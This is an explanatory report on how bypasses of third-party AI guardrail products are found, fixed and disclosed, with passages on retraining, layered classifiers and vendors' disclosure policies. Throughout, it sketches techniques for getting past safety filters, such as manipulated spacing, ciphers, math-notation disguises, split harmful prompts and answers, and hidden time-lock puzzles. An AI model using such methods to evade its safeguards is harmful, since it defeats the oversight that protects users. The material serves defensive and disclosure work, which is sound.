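# Disclosure Norms for Jailbreaks and Bypasses in Third-Party AI Safety Products

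## What is a third-party AI safety product, and how are software flaws normally disclosed?

A third-party AI safety product is a filter, classifier or monitor that one organisation supplies to protect an AI system run by another. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website may rent the language model from one company and buy a filter from another to screen customers' messages. Researchers regularly find inputs that get past such filters, and must then decide whom to tell, how long to wait and how much to publish.

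The disclosure rules for these products come from software security. The usual flaw there is a mistake in one vendor's code, and the usual response is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder (the person or group that discovers the flaw) tells the vendor privately, then publishes at an agreed time or after a deadline. The process includes an embargo, a period in which those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it, and the flaw receives a public catalogue number. Some finders also keep a disclosure log, a public record that they reported something, to whom and when. These practices developed around code that a vendor can inspect and correct. A filter that has learned its behaviour from examples differs from such code, starting with how it handles a single request.

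### One request, there and back

A guardrail filters a model's inputs or outputs by inspecting them and blocking or flagging some of them. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) use the word in the same way in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, which describes the guardrail product they run at Cisco. They apply it to the layer between users and a model that enforces a policy on what passes.

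Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes one such product, which customers can use with models in any cloud. When a user enters a prompt into an application, Model Armor inspects it, and the application passes it to the language model, sometimes after removing sensitive details. Model Armor then inspects the model's response before the user sees it. Amazon's equivalent follows a similar order, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. The service checks the prompt against all of the customer's policies in parallel. If the prompt violates any of them, the service discards the model's output and the user gets a message that the customer configured. If the prompt passes, the service checks the response and can replace it with the configured message or mask parts of it.

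Input and output checks are the most common, but checks can also run at other points. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for a library that developers build into their own applications, describes checks on retrieved documents, the flow of a conversation and the tools a model calls. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the research literature, also covers guardrails that read the model's internal states or gradients during processing. An outside vendor can offer those only if someone gives it access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model do not have. Most third-party products can therefore work only with the text going into and coming out of the model.

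A guardrail estimates how likely it is that an input breaks the rules, and somebody has to choose how likely is enough to flag it. Model Armor has three settings. "High" flags only near-certain violations, while "low and above" flags anything with a slight sign of one and so produces many more false positives, which are harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. Google Cloud advises customers to start with the settings that require more certainty and lower the threshold carefully. The choice of setting matters a good deal for disclosure because the same input can get past the filter at one customer and be blocked at another, even when both use the same software.

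### A bypass is not yet a jailbreak

A bypass is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that a guardrail should stop but lets through. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it produces what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak does so across a wide range of harmful requests. The two terms describe failures of different components, the guardrail and the model, which may belong to different companies, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

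*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows that a safeguard can fail completely while the model behind it still resists most harmful requests. The researchers placed seven safeguards from the research literature around two older open models. They did not test commercial guardrails or a model developer's own defences. One safeguard was a filter that flags text the model itself rates as improbable. It let through all 100 plainly worded harmful requests sent to the weaker model, Vicuna-7B, but only 7% of attempts drew a harmful answer, the same share as with no filter. The researchers then used an automated search to find fluent wordings that worked on the model. The filter still stopped nothing, and the success rate rose to 72%.

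The opposite case turned up in the same study. A separate classifier that read both prompts and responses blocked 96 of 100 of those optimised prompts, and attack success fell from 74% with no safeguard to 3%. Prompts of a kind that jailbreaks the bare model mostly got no further than the classifier. (A different method of attack brought the figure back up to 19%, so the 3% describes one attacker and not the classifier in general.)

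An attacker who faces both components therefore needs both failures at once: an input that passes the first check, moves the model, and yields an answer that passes the last check. How much protection this adds depends on whether the failures go together. Suppose the filter misses an attack with probability p₁ and the model complies with probability p₂. The chance that both fail on the same input is

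p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. If each fails one time in ten and the failures are unrelated, the attacker succeeds one time in a hundred. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 5.5 times in a hundred. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for any two layers that judge the same input; treating the model's own training as one of the layers is a small extension of it. So a finder who reports a bypass alone has shown that the filter fails, and has not yet shown what an attacker could get from the model behind it.

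*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, counts both kinds of failure as flaws. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a safety or security policy, including an unwritten one. This definition is broader than the security profession's "vulnerability", and it does not specify whose policy or whose flaw it is.

### Who can change what

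Five parties have a hand in the matter, and each controls something different.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Guardrail vendor | The detection model, the pattern rules and the timing of releases |
| Model developer | The model's training and its built-in safeguards |
| Deploying customer | The choice of model and guardrail, the thresholds and policies, and whether to block or only to log |
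| User | The prompt |
| Finder | Whom to tell, and when and what to publish |

Whether a safety product stops a harmful prompt depends partly on the customer. Model Armor has an "inspect only" mode, which records violations but lets them pass, and Google Cloud recommends starting there. Even in blocking mode, the service only returns a verdict, and the customer's application has to act on it. A harmful prompt that reaches the model may therefore come from a miss by the vendor's detector, a setting the customer chose, or an error in the code connecting the service to the application. An outside finder sees the same result in all three cases. Vendors also document what their products don't cover. Model Armor, for instance, does not screen audio or video, and it is unclear whether a miss within a documented gap counts as a flaw.

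The roles can overlap. Google develops models and also sells a guardrail, Model Armor, which is a third-party product when used with another company's model but closer to a developer's own safeguard when used with Google's. A user may also be the finder, often discovering the flaw by accident.

### Hosted filters and downloadable weights

What the vendor can do about a bypass depends heavily on where the guardrail runs. The vendor runs a hosted filter itself, and the customer's application sends text to it over the network. Model Armor, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft Azure's Prompt Shields are all hosted filters. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* page warns customers that the service may miss attacks and may flag legitimate prompts. The vendor can change a hosted filter without anyone else having to act. AWS tells customers that it periodically updates the models behind its guardrails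 to deal with new attacks, and that updates "apply automatically and require no action on your part". It also advises them to keep testing, which is sensible because an automatic update may make the filter block things it used to allow.

Swanda and colleagues describe how Cisco updates its guardrail. Signatures, which are patterns that match the text of a known attack, can be released quickly. A retrained detection model takes several days to weeks, because the team first runs it alongside the old one to look for harmless traffic that it would wrongly block. Several versions of the guardrail run at once while customers are moved across gradually, so on any given day two customers of the same hosted product may be behind different filters.

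The other kind of product is a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which customers download and run on their own machines. Meta offers Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 in this form, along with LlamaFirewall, a tool for coordinating several such models, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools*. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes. Its main attraction for businesses, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, is that the classifier applies a written policy, so a company can change the rules by editing a document instead of collecting examples and retraining. *TRACE* (2026) tests 18 guardrail models, including others from Google, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the research institute Ai2. Many of these are built on another developer's model. NVIDIA's NemotronGuard, for example, is based on Meta's Llama 3.1, and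 Ai2's WildGuard on a Mistral model.

A vendor of downloadable weights can publish a better version but cannot replace the copies already on customers' servers. Attackers can also download the weights and study them. David Krueger, a safety researcher at Mila, told Nolan that this would make it easier to find ways around the classifiers. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term problems but stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of Oxford thought determined attackers would succeed anyway, since he and his colleagues had recently come across a method that got past all the major developers' own safeguards about 95% of the time. The three disagree more about the balance of effects than about the facts, and none of them offered a measurement of the net effect of releasing a classifier's weights.

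Acquisitions have also made it harder to tell who the vendor is. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight purchases of AI-security start-ups within 18 months, together worth more than $2 billion. Cisco paid an estimated $500 million for Robust Intelligence, Check Point about $300 million for Lakera, F5 $180 million for CalypsoAI and Palo Alto Networks $650 million for Protect AI. In 2026 Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Portkey, a gateway it plans to use to inspect all of a customer's AI traffic. Someone who finds a bypass for a start-up's filter may now have to report it to a much larger company, where the filter is one of dozens of features.

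The trend may go further. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, the industry analyst Jonathan Care predicted that gateways and model providers' own guardrails would absorb standalone detectors of prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text to make a model ignore its operator. This is only one analyst's forecast, but the purchases are consistent with it.

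### An ordinary bug, from report to update

Suppose a researcher finds an ordinary software bug. A specially made document causes a PDF reader to write data outside the memory set aside for it, and an attacker could use this to run code on the victim's computer. Nobody else seems to know about the bug.

CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has the longest experience of such cases, having coordinated disclosures since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* describes coordinated disclosure as gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties who need it, and then telling everyone, including the public, about the flaw and its remedy. Its *CVD in a Nutshell* divides the work into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

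Our researcher begins by writing privately to the company that makes the PDF reader. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for bugs in software from Google and other companies, also reports bugs privately, sending a detailed technical description to whoever will develop the fix. If the finder cannot reach the company, or if the faulty code is in several companies' products, CERT/CC can pass the report to every affected company and publish a note about it.

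The vendor's analysts then try to confirm the bug and decide how urgent it is. They may conclude that it is not a security problem or that they will not fix it. If so, Google Project Zero publishes the details with the label "WontFix" and stops treating the bug as a vulnerability, reasoning that a bug with no security consequence needs no secrecy. Usually, though, the vendor accepts the report and starts on a patch, and the details stay under embargo while it works. Many finders limit the embargo, to 90 days in Project Zero's case, to give the vendor a reason to hurry.

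Before a vulnerability is published, it receives an identifier made up of a year and a number, such as CVE-2016-7613. The CVE Program keeps a public catalogue with one record for each vulnerability, which ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, says lets professionals be sure they are discussing the same issue. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, each within a stated scope that is often a vendor's own products. CyberScoop dates the system's expansion to 2016, and ENISA now counts 510 CNAs from 42 countries, plus one with no country affiliation.

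A vulnerability usually gets two more labels. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of weakness. The PDF bug would come under "out-of-bounds write", along with thousands of unrelated bugs in other programs. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. According to Vectra AI's *CVE explained*, the CNA checks the report, assigns the identifier and publishes the record, and then the US National Vulnerability Database adds a CVSS score and a standardised list of affected products.

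Finally, the vendor releases the patch with an advisory, a short notice that lists the affected versions and the version that fixes the bug. Some customers install the update within hours, and some never do. In CERT/CC's order, public awareness comes before deployment because people cannot install a patch they have not heard of. With a hosted guardrail, the vendor can deploy the change everywhere first and may see no need to tell anyone afterwards.

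### Four assumptions in the sequence

The steps fit together because certain things are normally true of software, and coordinated disclosure leans on four of them.

Waiting to disclose a software flaw until it is patched makes sense when a patch nearly always arrives. Of the 2,131 vulnerabilities that Google Project Zero had reported under a deadline by July 2025, only 95 became public before users had a patch. Guardrail vendors do not promise such a definitive fix. Swanda and colleagues, who sell a guardrail, write that to their knowledge every current detection system can be bypassed under some conditions. Vendors can quickly block a reported attack, but that may not repair the flaw.

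A software flaw normally has one vendor responsible for fixing it. Google Project Zero reports flaws to that vendor and by default refuses to share reports with other affected organisations, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. In AI systems, the same flaw can affect many providers at once. Longpre and colleagues note that providers who receive a report do not pass it on by default, so the finder has to contact each one. Their evidence concerns general-purpose AI systems, mostly with the developers' own safeguards, and does not show how often a bypass of one separately supplied guardrail also works on another.

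Even in ordinary software, secrecy only partly keeps a flaw from others. Google Project Zero sees growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the bugs that researchers report. Ordinary software has had some protection because turning a typical Project Zero report into a practical attack takes considerable further work. But a report of a bypass often includes the input itself, and someone who obtains it may need to do little more than reuse it.

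The PDF vendor can list the affected versions as "version 12.3 and earlier", and every customer can check whether theirs is included. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the finder accessed it and where the finder was located, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name. For a guardrail, the customer's thresholds and policies matter too. Two companies may run identical copies of gpt-oss-safeguard with policies they each wrote themselves, so neither could tell from an advisory that names only the weights whether the bypass works on its system.

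## Can a vendor fix a bypass?

When the maker of a PDF reader fixes an out-of-bounds write, a programmer finds the line of code that writes past the end of a block of memory and adds a check. After that, no document can trigger the bug. A programmer can't fix a learned classifier this way, because its output depends on millions or billions of numbers that training set together, and nobody can identify the few that caused a particular miss. The vendor can instead move the threshold, clean up the input, retrain on new examples or put a second classifier behind the first. Any of these may stop a reported bypass, but they differ in how many related inputs they also stop and how many harmless requests they block.

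### Moving the threshold

The quickest fix is to lower the threshold, which is the score above which the filter blocks an input. If the classifier gives the reported input a score of 0.45, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 blocks it, along with every other attack that scores between 0.4 and 0.5. This doesn't stop a bypass that the classifier scores as clearly harmless, such as 0.02, and a careful attacker aims for a score like that.

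The fix also blocks harmless requests that score in the same band as the attacks. In an invented example, a filter checks a million harmless requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, or 5,000. A fix raises the false positive rate to 1%, so the filter blocks another 5,000 harmless requests a day. Attackers send 100 prompts a day using the reported technique, and the fix stops 95 of them. Customers then lose about 53 more harmless requests for every attack stopped. That tradeoff may be well worth making if the filter guards against help with weapons, but very bad if it keeps a shop's chatbot from swearing.

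The better a classifier separates attacks from everything else, the fewer false positives a vendor has to accept to catch more attacks. Groq, a company that hosts models for others, lists Meta's Prompt Guard 2 as catching 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. But such figures apply only to the kind of attack tested. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested another Meta filter, Llama Guard 3, which caught 85% of a curated set of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of acceptable cases. On a benchmark of malicious instructions planted in the material that AI agents read, it caught only 54%, at about the same false positive rate. To close that gap by changing the threshold alone, a vendor would have to accept many more false positives.

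### Cleaning up the input

Some bypasses disguise a familiar request with odd spacing or broken-up words. Classifiers read text in short chunks called tokens, and odd spacing can split an ordinary word into chunks that were rare in the classifier's training data. The vendor can undo the disguise before the classifier reads the text, which is called normalising the input, or change how the classifier splits text so that the disguise has less effect. Meta changed how text is split in the second version of its downloadable filter. Its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, lists a new way of forming tokens that is meant to resist manipulated whitespace and fragmented words.

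This is the closest equivalent to the PDF fix. Where it works, it removes one kind of disguise from every request, including requests nobody has reported. It does not remove paraphrase, translation or role-play. It should add few false positives, since harmless prose rarely depends on strange spacing, though computer code sometimes does. Meta reports fewer false positives for the new version but attributes the reduction to changes in the training, so the effect of the new tokens alone is unknown.

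Customers who downloaded the old version still have it. On its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page, Meta tells developers to migrate. It also recommends that they split long prompts into segments and scan each one, because the filter reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta can't repair flaws in that splitting step, because it runs in the customer's own code.

### Retraining on examples

To retrain, a vendor collects examples of the bypass, adds harmless examples for contrast and trains the classifier again. People disagree about how much this achieves. Google has said that it does not think disclosure programmes are the right answer to jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote and dispute that statement in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class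 of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. (Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the research programme MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.) Both sides are talking about model developers' own safeguards, but much of the relevant evidence comes from separate filters.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the idea. The researchers put Llama Guard 2, an older downloadable filter from Meta, in front of three language models and attacked the models with six known jailbreak strategies. The defenders saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to a thousand imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the filter on these imitations and on harmless conversations.

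The success rate of attacks using the same strategies then fell more than 240-fold. For variants that the filter was not trained on, such as a different cipher, it fell more than 15-fold. Averaged over both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone and about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. They also tried pattern rules, which a language model wrote to match the text of the attacks. With one example, these rules cut the success rate of the familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than retraining did.

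Peng and colleagues set the retrained filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate where it was, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. They caution that some of the improvement may come from the filter getting used to the test material, because Meta had probably not trained Llama Guard 2 on that collection of conversations. A larger limitation is that they prepared the variants in advance. They acknowledge that someone who studies the retrained filter and looks for its particular weaknesses might do better.

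There is also evidence from a commercial third-party product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that retrains the guardrail of Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Staff confirm a bypass and supply at least 30 examples. The system then writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and retrains and tests the guardrail. Each round takes 16 hours, or 24 if the guardrail needs an extra stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system resolved 14 of the 15 new threats Sangfor faced. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and passed it to staff.

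The filter improved on more than the wording of the examples. For three jailbreak techniques, Ming and colleagues rebuilt published attacks that were not used in training. They scored the filter on F1, which counts both misses and false alarms and runs up to 100. Over the six rounds they describe, the scores on these attacks rose from 75 to 94, 82 to 97 and 71 to 92.

In the same results, retraining on some threats gave only limited protection against another, a technique that disguises requests as mathematical notation. The original filter scored 58 on this technique, and 69 after five rounds of retraining on other threats. It reached 97 only after a round aimed at that technique. Someone who had this sixth bypass could have kept using it almost as effectively while the vendor fixed the first five.

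False positives fell in both rounds of retraining for which Ming and colleagues give the rates. The original filter blocked 67% of the harmless role-play prompts in the test set, while the retrained one blocked 1.7% and caught slightly more attacks. For requests about gambling, the share of harmful requests caught rose from 43% to 99%, and the share of harmless ones blocked fell from 18% to 1.5%. The false positive rate also depended on the choice of training examples. It was 8.8% on gambling when the researchers kept only the examples that the old filter had classified wrongly or with low confidence. All these rates come from test sets built around the new threats, so a customer can't use them to predict how many ordinary requests the new version will block.

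Careless retraining can make a filter worse. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that two widely used filters had learned to treat words common in attacks, such as "ignore", as enough to classify text as malicious, and so blocked harmless sentences containing them. Some current filters still do this. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested filters on harmless prompts containing one, two or three suspicious-looking words. The Granite guardrail's false positive rate rose from 1.77% with one such word to 10.62% with three. Two other filters had no false positives at any level, so the problem isn't inevitable.

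Swanda and colleagues point out that mislabeled training examples are another difficulty. If the people or programs labeling harmless examples get 2% wrong, the vendor can hardly expect a false positive rate of 0.5%. Text signatures are more predictable. Cisco's team scans each new one against all its stored prompts to see what would change.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether a vendor can fix a reported technique. A vendor with a working retraining process can block most uses of it within days, starting from a handful of examples. Google's description fits the larger task of reaching a point where people stop finding new techniques. Nothing in Sangfor's record suggests that six rounds of retraining brought that point any closer.

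### Adding a second layer

A second classifier can catch what the first one misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a fix, describing how Anthropic, a model developer, rebuilt the classifiers that stop its own Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous system checked prompts and answers with separate classifiers, and testers got past it by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own.

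The researchers first replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. In tests by paid attackers, serious bypasses fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, roughly half the rate, but the safeguards needed about 50% more computing power. The researchers then split the work between two classifiers. A small one reads everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one, which decides. Because the small classifier only refers requests, it can flag them far more readily than a filter that refuses them outright.

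That arrangement eases the trade-off between missed attacks and false positives. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. The final 2026 version flags 0.05% of real traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Experts outside the bounty programme broke an intermediate version, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

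A third-party vendor can copy only part of this, because the small classifier in the final system reads the model's internal states, which most outside vendors cannot see. Vendors can still chain two text classifiers, and a customer can buy the second from a different vendor. But two classifiers trained on the same examples may well let the same input through, in which case the second adds little.

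### The June 2026 update to Claude Fable 5

Few companies describe an individual fix in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one for a classifier that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests. The classifier is again a model developer's own safeguard, not a third-party product.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, and this finding led to the model's temporary suspension. The researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 30 June Anthropic announced that it had trained a new classifier to target that behaviour. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the model may still give some information in a very small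 share of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. A programmer who wants to find and fix a flaw in some code writes much the same prompt as someone who wants to exploit it. Anthropic had also widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. In its more detailed account of the safeguards, Anthropic includes debugging and secure coding among the uses that the classifier is not supposed to block, but expects it to block some of them anyway.

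Fable 5 passes a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user, so a false positive leads to a weaker answer rather than a refusal. Anthropic also promises to refine the classifier, though that may take a while. Earlier in June, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives from a different set of Fable 5 safeguards while the company adjusted them to new threats.

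Even with the update, Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks. It writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to them.

OpenAI's experience is similar. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks of its GPT-5.6 model, mitigates them and tests again. It also used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's own report on the model. OpenAI addressed the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further work to uncover similar methods. The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI updated that model's safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

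### What the proofs rule out

These problems may arise because the technology is young, and better classifiers may solve them. Several theoretical results bear on whether they will, but these results are easy to overstate.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that read prompts in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see the model's weights, that innocent prompts vary widely, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are coded messages that anyone can write quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing.

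Under those assumptions, for any source of innocent prompts there is some model, and some source of harmful prompts, for which no such filter can tell the harmful from the innocent. The argument runs roughly as follows. The attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle that takes *t* steps to open, and conceals the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. If the filter can afford T₁ steps and the model T₂, with

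T₁ < t ≤ T₂,

the model can open the puzzle and follow the instruction, while the filter cannot even detect that there is one. A filter as powerful as the model would escape the argument, but then someone has to make sure that the filter itself is safe, and the customer might as well use it in place of the model.

The assumption about speed fits commercial guardrails, which are usually much smaller than the models they protect. But the proof also requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them, and Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived. They answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody used them to steal money. That is a fair warning, but the theorem only rules out a general guarantee that an efficient prompt filter will work for every model. It doesn't establish how often any filter on the market fails, or that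 a vendor can't fix a particular bypass.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider filters on a model's output with no limit on computing time. If the model can produce any string of text, a perfect filter, one that misses nothing and never blocks wrongly, is possible if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a rule about what a program will do when run generally is not. For an undecidable policy, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs, and correcting any finite number of them still leaves infinitely many. Those outputs may hardly ever occur, however, and Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum error rate and does not show that guardrails are ineffective.

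NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust to every adversarial prompt. He advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating and limit the damage when an attack gets through, until finding a new bypass takes more resources than attackers have.

A vendor can also look for gaps in a particular classifier without waiting for an attack. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies formal verification, a kind of mathematical checking, to classifiers built on three language models and finds regions in all of them where harmful content could pass. The method works on a classifier's internal representation of text, so finding such a region does not provide a prompt that lands in it.

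### Three meanings of "fixed"

A vendor who says that a bypass is fixed could mean any of three things.

The narrowest claim a vendor can make is that the filter now blocks the exact input that got through. Anyone with access to the same version and settings can check this by sending the input again. The vendor can guarantee it with an exact text match, which adds almost no false positives. But the fix may help very little, since changing a few words could get the input through again.

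A stronger claim is that the filter blocks the input's rewordings. A vendor can only express this as a rate, which depends on the rewordings it tries. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the same retrained filter performed far better on familiar strategies than on new variants. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a sensible precaution. Before changing anything, the team divides its examples into one set for designing the fix and others for judging it. It keeps all variants from one attack campaign in the same set so that the test doesn't contain near-copies of what the team has already seen. Anthropic's 99% figure is a claim of this stronger kind about one reported technique, and the company doesn't say how it chose the test cases.

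The strongest claim is that the class is closed, meaning that nobody will find another input of the same kind that works. No vendor discussed here has shown that. Sangfor's system closes a threat only after the filter has scored at least 95 on a test set and lost no more than five points on any earlier threat, which is good evidence for the second claim. For policies that depend on what a text means or does, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and attacker. Sangfor's role-play results are already nearly in that form. In a test set drawn mostly from customers' traffic, the filter caught 97.7% of the attacks and blocked 1.7% of the harmless prompts.

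## How do vendors receive reports of bypasses?

Vendors find some bypasses themselves, but they learn of many from academics, companies that test AI systems, and customers trying out a filter before they rely on it. Often the only channel available to these outsiders for reporting a bypass is meant for something else.

### What 264 vendors put in writing

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the AI products that Gartner, a market research firm, lists in nine categories and merged the entries so that each company appeared once. For each company, they searched the web, the large bug bounty platforms (which host programmes that pay finders for reports) and security.txt files (where websites name a contact for security problems), then checked the company's own site. For vendors that mention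 AI, they also compared old versions of the policy, up to August 2025.

Piao and colleagues found no channel for security reports, not even an email address, at 96 of the 264 companies (36%). The share without a channel was 8% among model providers and 68% among data science and machine learning platforms. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers give no separate figures for companies that sell guardrails, so a finder can't tell from the study how likely the maker of a particular filter is to have a channel.

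The study's percentages for particular kinds of flaw are based on far fewer policies. Jailbreaks are in scope in 27% of the policies that mention them, prompt injection in 71%, and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misread them, in 80%. Only five policies mention adversarial examples.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it | Share of mentions | Share of all 264 vendors |
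|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 4 | 80% | 1.5% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% | 3.8% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% | 3.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% | 1.1% |

Three companies stated in writing that they accept reports of jailbreaks. The other 261 may still accept them. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy but has patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

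A guardrail bypass could go in several rows of this table. It is arguably an adversarial example, because someone wrote the input so that a classifier would misclassify it. It may also carry a prompt injection, and the finder may well call it a jailbreak. The counts are too small to show that the label determines how a vendor responds, but the pattern fits what Piao and colleagues say about the policies in general. Vendors nearly always accept a flaw they define by the security goal it breaks, such as keeping one customer's data from another, and more often exclude one they define as a jailbreak or as harmful output. A finder probably does better to explain what an attacker could do with the bypass than to lead with the word "jailbreak".

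Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These address AI flaws explicitly. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Nvidia, add AI products or AI flaws to their existing lists without much explanation. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, keep AI issues out of the main programme but offer another address for them, with no reward.
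- **Silent (115 vendors).** These have a channel but haven't updated their policies for AI. Among them are 49 that use a bounty platform whose own form offers AI categories, so a finder can file a report without knowing whether the vendor will consider it.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** These are the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright.

(The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse make 53, five more than the 48 that mention AI, so the boundaries are a little looser than the exact counts suggest.)

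Even the nine most welcoming vendors may not accept reports of bypasses. Google and Meta are both among the nine, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, both exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes. The nine vendors are clear about their policies, including what they will reject, and some pay well for the AI flaws they accept. Of 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

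### Reasons for turning reports away

The most common reason vendors gave for excluding an AI flaw, cited by eight of them, was that the finder could not demonstrate enough impact. Seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model, five said the results are hard to reproduce, and four accepted the risk as low. Two, including OpenAI, argued that nobody can patch such flaws directly. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* adds that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its effect on other users hard to assess.

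These companies were mostly thinking of their own chatbots and models, and some of their reasons apply less to a separate guardrail. A customer who gets a shop's chatbot to swear affects only their own session, but customers often buy prompt injection filters to protect users from instructions that somebody else planted in a web page or an email. When such a filter misses an attack, it affects someone other than the attacker. A guardrail bypass is also easier to reproduce, because a classifier with a fixed version and settings should normally give the same input the same score, while a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time.

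A guardrail vendor will find it even harder to call a missed attack normal behaviour, since detecting attacks is all its product does. The vendor can fairly reply that every classifier makes some mistakes, so a single missed input may not be a defect. An easy method that reliably produces misses is different, because an attacker can use it at will. A vendor could reasonably treat isolated misses as training data and these methods as vulnerabilities. The claim that nobody can patch such flaws directly is also weaker for guardrails, since retraining can block most uses of a reported technique.

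### Reports about separately supplied guardrails

Mindgard, a London company that sells automated testing of AI systems, has published the dates of several reports about other companies' guardrails. According to *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, Mindgard told Microsoft on 4 March 2024 that simple changes to a text could get it past the moderation filter in Azure AI Content Safety, a hosted service. Microsoft acknowledged the report three days later. On 6 June Mindgard reported a similar problem with Prompt Shield, the same service's detector of jailbreaks and prompt injection. Microsoft rated the issue moderate in severity and said fixes would come in later updates. By October Microsoft had deployed what Mindgard calls stronger mitigations.

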